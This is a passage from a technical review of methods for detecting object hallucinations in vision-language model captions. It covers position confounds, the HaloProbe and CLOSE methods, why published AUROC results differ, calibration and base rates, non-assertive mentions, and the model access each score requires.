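| All features | 93.5% |

Attention changes along the caption, so it also carries information about position. The middle row therefore doesn't show how well the network works without position information. A better test uses equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects at each position, so that position doesn't help tell them apart. On this test, the AUROC of a network trained on ordinary captions fell from 92.2% to 87.6%. Most of its performance remained, so the separate heads contain information beyond position.

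A harsher test reversed the usual pattern by taking hallucinated objects from positions 10 to 30 and real ones from positions 110 to 130. A network trained directly on ordinary captions was right only 52.7% of the time, little better than guessing. The full *HaloProbe* method, which learns about position separately, reached 62.3%. A detector with useful visual information can therefore still fail badly when position is misleading.

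### The case for using position

In ordinary captions, objects mentioned later are more likely to be hallucinated. Chen and colleagues suggest that models name large, obvious objects first and smaller ones, which are harder to recognise, later. As the caption grows, the model may also become more likely to infer objects from what it has already written. Anyone who wants to catch as many errors as possible in ordinary captions therefore has good reason to use position.

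*HaloProbe* does so openly. One network learns $g$, the probability that an object is real given its position and the number of times it has appeared. A second network learns from attention and output confidence, using training data in which real and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position, so position can't serve as a shortcut. Its estimate is $f$. The detector combines the two:

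$$p(\text{real}) = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the model's internal signals give $f = 0.6$, slightly in favour of the object being real. If 90% of objects at that point in the caption are real, the combined probability is 93%. If only half are real, it is 60%.

Leaving out the position and repetition features made the method much worse at its main task, correcting captions. Averaged over three ways of correcting LLaVA-1.5's captions, 36.1% of the corrected captions still contained a hallucinated object, compared with 19.4% when the features were included.

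A detector that uses position therefore isn't necessarily a bad one. But a high AUROC doesn't show that a score measures visual evidence if a token count does equally well. What matters is how much the score adds to position, and Chen and colleagues tested this by combining scores with logistic regression, a simple trained classifier. They started with position and added the other scores in groups. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the AUPRC rose as follows:

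| Scores in the combination | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + Internal confidence | 0.66 |
| + NLL and entropy | 0.71 |

On LLaVA, SVAR and PAS added almost nothing, though they are two of the best scores by AUROC on their own. NLL and entropy, the two weakest, raised the result by 0.05 even when added after all the others, so they detect some hallucinations that the other scores miss. Each group's contribution depends on the order in which the groups were added, because a later group gets credit only for information the earlier ones lack. On Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, SVAR and PAS improved the result substantially, while NLL and entropy contributed less than on LLaVA. These combinations needed 5,000 labelled images for training, so they show what information the scores contain but are not training-free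 detectors.

### Why published figures for the same score differ

The benchmark also shows how much results can vary between studies. Park and Li tested six of the same scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B with COCO photographs, but most of their AUROCs were lower:

| Score | Park and Li | Chen and colleagues | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 63.7% | 72.4% | 8.7 |
| Entropy | 64.0% | 73.4% | 9.4 |
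| Internal confidence | 72.9% | 78.6% | 5.7 |
| SVAR | 74.7% | 81.1% | 6.4 |
| Contextual Lens | 75.4% | 79.3% | 3.9 |
| GLSim | 83.7% | 83.5% | −0.2 |

The two protocols look almost identical. Both use 5,000 randomly chosen photographs, greedy decoding, captions of up to 512 tokens, and the first token of each object's first mention. With about 19,000 object mentions, the sampling error of Park and Li's AUROC for NLL is about half a point, so a difference of nearly nine points is too large to be due to chance.

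Several differences in the details could contribute:

- **Finding the object's name.** Chen and colleagues check that a match is a separate word. If a program mistakes the start of "tablecloth" for "table", it reads the score from the wrong token.
- **Excluded words.** They also leave out "orange", which usually refers to a colour. This probably matters little for LLaVA, because the problem mainly affected Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.
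- **Labels and photographs.** Hallucinated objects made up 25.1% of the mentions in their test and 21.7% in Park and Li's. The share itself doesn't affect AUROC, but the gap suggests that the two studies differed in how they matched or labelled objects.
- **Where the program reads the score.** The model predicts a word at the position before it, so a program that reads the probability one step too late gets the probability of a different word. Attention and hidden states can likewise come from the step that predicts the object or from the object word itself.

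Wrong labels or badly matched words should have lowered GLSim's AUROC along with the others, but the two groups' results for GLSim agree closely. It therefore seems more likely that the groups implemented the other scores differently, although the published protocols aren't enough to be sure.

The figures from Hoang-Xuan and colleagues are harder still to reconcile. On the same model, they report an AUROC of 56.5% for NLL and 71.7% for entropy, while in both of the other studies the two scores differed by about one point or less. Their own scores were also almost equal (64.0% and 64.3%) on photographs from Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 object categories. Their prompt was worded slightly differently, but that seems unlikely to explain a 15-point gap that appears on only one dataset.

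The decoding method has a smaller effect. When Hoang-Xuan and colleagues switched from greedy decoding to nucleus sampling, which draws each word from the most probable candidates, NLL rose to 59.9% and entropy to 75.3%. We would expect this, since sampling adds mistakes that were not the model's first choice. PAS stayed at about 84%.

These differences affect how much better each new method appears to be. GLSim beats NLL by 20 points in Park and Li's results but by only 11 in Chen and colleagues' results. A lead of a few points over a figure copied from another paper is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

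Chen and colleagues recommend that every new study report the result for position alone. This would also help explain such disagreements, because using position involves no choice of layers or weights and doesn't require access to the model's internals. If two studies agreed on position but not on NLL, the likely cause would be how they computed NLL. If they also disagreed on position, the first things to check would be the captions, the labels and the word matching.

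## Turning a score into a flag: thresholds, base rates and mentions that assert nothing

AUROC measures how well a score ranks mentions, but a detector needs a threshold to decide whether to flag each one. Even with a good ranking, most flags can be wrong if the model rarely hallucinates. Some flagged mentions also make no claim about the image.

### Ranking and calibration

A score is calibrated if we can read it as a probability, so that 80% of the mentions with a score of 0.8 are hallucinated. The raw scores in the earlier sections don't work this way. SVAR runs from 0 to 14 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, and NLL has no upper limit. Recalibration uses labelled examples to fit a function $g$ that turns a score into a probability. If $g$ always increases, the mentions stay in the same order:

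$$s(a) < s(b) \;\Rightarrow\; g(s(a)) < g(s(b))$$

AUROC depends only on this order, so it doesn't change. The table applies an invented recalibration to the street scene from the first section.

| Object named | In the image? | Raw score | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| handbag | yes | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| bench | no | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| car | yes | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| dog | no | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| cell phone | yes | 0.2 | 0.12 |
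| person | yes | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The recalibrated scores add up to 2, the number of absent objects. But the absent dog still ranks below the handbag and the car, so this kind of recalibration can't help detect a hallucinated object that the model is confident about.

A method can also rank well but be badly calibrated. *HalluScan* (2026) compares six ways of detecting hallucinations in text-only language models. Self-consistency had the second-highest AUROC, 63.8%, but where it gave scores between 0.05 and 0.20, the actual hallucination rate was between 39% and 69%. The best-calibrated method ranked fourth by AUROC.

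Calibration is useful for choosing a threshold. Suppose that a wrong flag costs $C_f$ and a missed hallucination costs $C_m$. If a mention has probability $p$ of being hallucinated, flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_f$ and leaving it has an expected cost of $p\,C_m$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If missing a hallucination is three times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold is 0.25. In the street scene, that threshold would flag the handbag, the bench, the car and the dog.

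### Combining scores to change the order

To rank the dog above the car, a detector needs information that the first score lacks. If a second score gives the dog 0.7 and the car 0.2, averaging the two raw scores gives the dog 0.6 and the car 0.4, which puts the dog first.

This is why the combination of scores that Chen and colleagues fitted to labelled images can catch hallucinations that a single score misses. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the full combination had an AUROC of 89%, six points above position alone. But on the newer Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, internal confidence, NLL and entropy added little to the other scores.

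In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) combine scores but rely much less on labels. For each object in the model's caption, they first ask the model a question such as "Is there a dog in this image?", showing it the image but not the caption. The score is the probability of "yes", and a low value suggests a hallucination. On COCO photographs, this score's AUROC was 92.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 95.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, higher than any training-free internal score from the earlier sections achieved on these models.

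Even so, the models answered "yes" for 38% to 56% of their own hallucinations, depending on the model and dataset. The probabilities for these objects overlapped with those for real ones, so no threshold could separate them. Wang and Lai added a second score from a linear classifier applied to the hidden state at the object's name. They trained it on labels guessed from four signals, such as how much the hidden state changes when a grey image replaces the photograph. They used the most suspicious mentions by these signals as examples of hallucinations, and the least suspicious half as examples of real objects.

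Among objects with similar "yes" probabilities, the direct question alone separated real objects from hallucinated ones with an AUROC of only 50% to 77%. Adding the hidden states raised the AUROC to between 65% and 86%. Across all objects, the gain was small (about two points for LLaVA and one for Qwen) because the direct question already ranked most of them correctly. The method still used labelled images to choose which layers to read.

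### Thresholds that don't transfer

The same "yes" probability can be high for one model and low for another. To refuse the most suspicious 35% of mentions, Wang and Lai needed a threshold of 0.75 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 on Qwen3-VL-8B. At those thresholds, a mention with a probability of 0.999 would be kept on LLaVA but refused on Qwen.

Setting the threshold as a rank avoids this problem. The detector stores the scores of earlier mentions and rejects a new mention if its score would fall in the most suspicious fraction $q$ of them. If new mentions resemble the $n$ stored ones, the fraction rejected will be within $1/(n+1)$ of $q$, whatever the scale of the score. In 18 test runs, the fraction rejected was within 3.3 percentage points of the target.

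This controls how many mentions the detector refuses, but not how many refusals are right. When their full method refuses an object, the model goes back and rewrites that part of the caption without it. On 500 COCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's original captions named 1,232 real objects and 422 hallucinated ones, leaving out words that CHAIR had miscounted. The results were:

| Target share refused | Hallucinated objects left | Real objects lost |
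|---|---|---|
| 20% | 177 | 50 |
| 30% | 86 | 144 |
| 40% | 29 | 276 |
| 50% | 13 | 412 |

Raising the share of refused mentions from 20% to 30% removed 91 more hallucinated objects and lost 94 more real ones. Raising it from 40% to 50% removed only 16 more hallucinated objects and lost 136 more real ones. Some loss is unavoidable at 50%, because only about a quarter of the objects were hallucinated. Even a detector that ranked the mentions perfectly would be wrong about roughly half of its refusals.

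Applying the same target share to a model that hallucinates less removes more real objects. With a target of 35% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hallucinated objects fell from 163 to 2, but the captions lost 246 of their 1,083 real objects.

### How many flags are right

If a share $\pi$ of mentions is hallucinated, and a detector catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the real ones, its precision is

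$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table shows how a hypothetical detector that catches 50% of hallucinated objects and wrongly flags 10% of real ones would perform on 1,000 mentions at three hallucination rates.

| Hallucination rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 140 | 72 | 66% |
| 13% | 65 | 87 | 43% |
| 7% | 35 | 93 | 27% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, but the share of correct flags falls from two in three to about one in four.

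The rates of 28% and 7% come from *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026), which reports 28.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 5.7% to 8.9% for four newer open models. The 13% is the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in Wang and Lai's captions, after removing CHAIR's miscounts. Hsu and colleagues measured only 6.6% for the same model. One likely reason is that they stopped captions at 128 tokens, while Wang and Lai allowed 512, and hallucinated objects tend to come late. The two groups also used different word lists. A precision measured on short captions may therefore not apply to long ones, even from the same model.

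If the scores for real and hallucinated objects follow bell curves of equal width, as assumed earlier, catching 50% of hallucinated objects while wrongly flagging 10% of real ones requires an AUROC of about 82%. The best training-free scores reach this on LLaVA-1.5, but none exceeded 75% on the four newer models that Hsu and colleagues tested. SVAR reached 75% on LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, where it would catch about 37% of hallucinated objects while wrongly flagging 10% of real ones. At that model's hallucination rate of 5.7%, fewer than one flag in five would be correct.

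For two in three flags to be correct at a hallucination rate of 7%, a detector that catches half of the hallucinations can wrongly flag at most 1.9% of real objects. Assuming, as before, that the scores follow bell curves, this requires an AUROC of about 93%. Wang and Lai's direct question has an AUROC close to this, but its scores may not follow bell curves.

A detector with a high AUROC can still have modest precision. The best version of Kogilathota and colleagues' trained probes had an AUROC above 89% on seven of eight models. At the thresholds that best balanced precision and recall, it caught 57% to 80% of hallucinated answers, but only 48% to 57% of its flags were correct.

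The hallucination rate also affects calibration. Suppose a detector calibrated on a model with a hallucination rate of 28% gives a mention a 60% probability of being hallucinated, or odds of 1.5. On a model with a rate of 7%, the odds before seeing the score are about a fifth as high. If the scores of real and hallucinated objects are each distributed as before, the correct odds are 0.29, a probability of about 22%. Without this correction, the detector would greatly overstate the chance of a hallucination.

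### Objects named without a claim

"A bench for people to sit on" mentions people but doesn't claim that any are in the picture. Hsu and colleagues call such mentions non-assertive and divide them into four kinds:

- **Purpose:** the object is what something is for, or what someone is waiting for, as in the bench example.
- **Negation:** the caption denies that the object is there, as in "no cars are visible".
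- **Depictive:** the object appears only as a picture or other representation, as in "a painting of a ship".
- **Hedged:** the caption marks the object as uncertain, as in "possibly a remote control".

A detector should flag an object only if the caption asserts it and the image doesn't contain it. To test whether detectors do this, Hsu and colleagues built NAME-Bench, a set of 25,497 object mentions from captions that five models wrote for COCO photographs. GPT-4o judged from the caption alone whether each mention was an assertion, and COCO's annotations determined whether the object was present. Two people checked 250 mentions and agreed with GPT-4o on about 91%.

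In ordinary captions, non-assertive mentions, which don't claim that the object is present, made up 1.3% of LLaVA-1.5's object mentions and 4.2% to 5.0% of the newer models'. NAME-Bench includes extra non-assertive mentions so that each kind can be studied separately. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 10% of the real, asserted objects in a separate calibration set, so even the training-free detectors needed labels for this step.

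On average, the training-free detectors flagged 31% of non-assertive mentions, compared with 56% for detectors trained without such examples. The table gives each training-free detector's range across the five models. VADE is similar to SVAR but averages attention to the image over all layers and a few neighbouring words.

| Score | Hedged | Depictive | Purpose | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | 48–67% | 4–22% | 66–83% | 97–100% |
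| VADE | 38–56% | 2–15% | 48–72% | 64–91% |
| Internal confidence | 23–49% | 19–38% | 13–49% | 39–84% |
| GLSim | 16–27% | 2–47% | 4–39% | 4–84% |
| PAS | 15–24% | 2–19% | 10–28% | 1–85% |
| NLL | 21–34% | 19–27% | 5–19% | 7–16% |
| Entropy | 18–33% | 21–34% | 3–12% | 4–7% |

SVAR flags nearly every negation because it treats weak attention to the image as a sign of hallucination. When a model writes "no cars are visible", there is usually no car to attend to, so the score looks the same as it would for a hallucinated car. The flag may be correct that the object is missing, but the caption already says so. SVAR rarely flags objects in paintings and logos, because the model has something to attend to, such as a painted ship. Position in the caption probably affects the scores too, because non-assertive mentions tend to come late, as hallucinations do.

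NLL and entropy each flag less than 35% of the mentions of all four kinds. They measure how predictable a word is, and negations and purpose phrases are highly predictable. In every model, 82% to 100% of the negations are about people or cars. Hedged and depictive mentions cover a much wider range of objects, and a model that writes "possibly a" may be undecided between several. This would explain why NLL and entropy flag these mentions more often.

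NLL and entropy may flag few non-assertive mentions partly because they catch few hallucinations, so the low rates don't show that these scores can be used to distinguish assertions from other mentions. On LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, NLL had an AUROC of 59%. Under the bell-curve assumption, this means it would catch about 17% of hallucinated objects at this threshold. It also flagged 17% of non-assertive mentions. Hsu and colleagues don't report how many hallucinations the training-free detectors caught, so we can't check this estimate directly.

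### The effect on precision and on the labels

Non-assertive mentions are rare, so they reduce precision only slightly. Suppose that 45 of 1,000 mentions from a newer model are non-assertive, and that 67 of the other 955 (7%) are hallucinated. The detector from the earlier example catches about 33 of these 67 and wrongly flags 89 real objects. If it also flags 31% of the non-assertive mentions, that adds 14 wrong flags to the 89 from real objects and lowers precision from 27% to about 25%.

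The effect on measured hallucination rates is much larger. CHAIR counts about half of non-assertive mentions as hallucinations. Hsu and colleagues estimate that these mentions make up 28% to 37% of the objects CHAIR counts as hallucinated on the four newer models, compared with about 2% on LLaVA-1.5. Under these labels, SVAR gets credit for flagging "no cars are visible", and a model would score better if it stopped using negations and hedges.

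Wang and Lai found a similar problem with partly different causes. Of the 440 hallucinations CHAIR counted for Qwen3-VL-8B, 127 were miscounts, including "orange" used as a colour, "seated" read as a seat, and objects mentioned in negations. After their method refused 35% of mentions, 123 of the 137 that CHAIR still counted were miscounts. Judging the method by CHAIR alone would make it look much less effective than it was.

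These errors don't necessarily change which detector performs best. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to remove words that didn't refer to objects in the image, including hypothetical people. This removed 10% to 15% of the objects for Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but the detectors' relative performance stayed much the same.

### A text filter and its cost

A trained detector can learn from examples not to flag non-assertive mentions. On LLaVA-1.5, such detectors flagged 18–52% of these mentions, and adding about 100 examples to their training data reduced this to 4–6%. Detectors for the newer models needed five to ten times as many examples for a similar result, and they then caught fewer hallucinations. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, the share caught by an attention-based detector fell from 64% to 51%.

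Training-free detectors can't learn in this way, so Hsu and colleagues put a filter in front of them. The model's language component reads the caption without the image, and a small classifier uses its hidden states to decide whether each mention is an assertion. The detector never flags a mention that the filter marks as non-assertive. The detector needs no training, but the filter was trained on ordinary mentions plus 20 non-assertive examples for LLaVA-1.5 and 76 to 108 for the other models, so the complete system is not training-free.

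The filter caught 62% to 69% of non-assertive mentions. The share of these mentions wrongly flagged fell from 14–57% to 2–19%, depending on the detector and model. But the filter also exempted 0.2% of real hallucinations on LLaVA-1.5 and 2.1% to 3.8% on the newer models.

In the example of 1,000 mentions, the filter would prevent about nine wrong flags. It would also exempt about two hallucinated objects, one of which the detector would have caught. This trade is reasonable for most uses, but less reasonable where a missed hallucination does far more harm than a wrong flag.

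The filter makes more mistakes on newer models because they tend to describe absent objects in a recognisable way, whether or not they claim the objects are present. A classifier given only the text separated hallucinated from real objects with an AUROC of 82% to 88% on these models, compared with 67% to 72% for position alone. On LLaVA-1.5, both reached 81%. The filter was worse at catching hedges than negations, and caught only 50% to 58% of hedges on the newer models.

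### Is a hedge a claim?

Hsu and colleagues treat "possibly a bird" as non-assertive, but acknowledge that this is a matter of convention. One argument for this is that the reader already knows the bird is uncertain, so a flag would add little. But the hedge still suggests that a bird is more likely than most other things. Someone who can't see the image may act on it, and would be misled if nothing there resembled a bird. The human annotators also agreed with GPT-4o less often on hedges (83%) than on negations (99%).

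The researchers therefore retrained five detectors with hedges labelled as claims, so that "possibly a bird" counted as a hallucination if there was no bird. On the four newer models, the detectors still flagged 29% to 58% of the remaining non-assertive mentions, so the problem with purpose phrases, depictions and negations doesn't depend on how hedges are labelled.

The choice of convention still matters when judging a detector on hedges. On the newer models, a probe of the middle layer's hidden states flagged 73% to 83% of hedged objects that were absent and 43% to 47% of those that were present. All of these flags are wrong if a hedge never counts as a hallucination, but under the other convention the probe catches most of the misleading hedges. Reporting hedges separately would let readers apply whichever convention suits their use.

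### What access each score needs

The choice of detector also depends on what the model's provider makes available.

| Access | Scores that become possible |
|---|---|
| Text only | position, share of resampled captions, "yes" or "no" answers to direct questions, consistency under blurred images or reworded questions |
| Token probabilities as well | NLL, approximate entropy, probability of "yes" |
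| Open weights | internal confidence, Instruction Lens Score, Contextual Lens, GLSim, VisER, SVAR, PAS, EAZY |

Entropy can only be approximated if the provider returns probabilities for just the most probable tokens. If the rest of a 32,000-token vocabulary has a total probability of $\rho$, treating it as one token can underestimate the entropy by up to about $10.4\,\rho$ nats. The error is at most about 0.2 nats if the returned tokens cover 98% of the probability, but can reach 3.1 nats if they cover 70%. Comparing a caption's probability with and without the image is harder, because the provider has to return probabilities for a fixed text that the model isn't generating.

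In July 2025, Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, for the chosen token and its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Access has since become less reliable. J_Kvt's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reported that these two models returned no token probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users wrote that the feature had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the API began rejecting their requests. One user had also lost it on Gemini 2.5.

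OpenAI's customers describe a similar change. According to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on the company's forum, GPT-4o provided token probabilities, but OpenAI's reasoning models, from o1-preview onward, have not. A later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the GPT-5 series' error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". These user reports are not official documentation, and they don't cover GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude.

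Even if a reasoning model returned probabilities, NLL might be less useful. The model may choose "bench" while reasoning, before it starts the caption, and the word could then have a high probability for the same reason that "table" does after "dining".

The experiments on NAME-Bench and by Chen and colleagues used only open models, so they don't show how well NLL or entropy works on leading commercial ones. A user who can see only a model's text can still ask it whether each object is in the image. In Wang and Lai's tests, the models answered "no" for 44% to 62% of their own hallucinations. But without the probability behind each answer, the user can't adjust the threshold to catch more hallucinations or reduce wrong flags.
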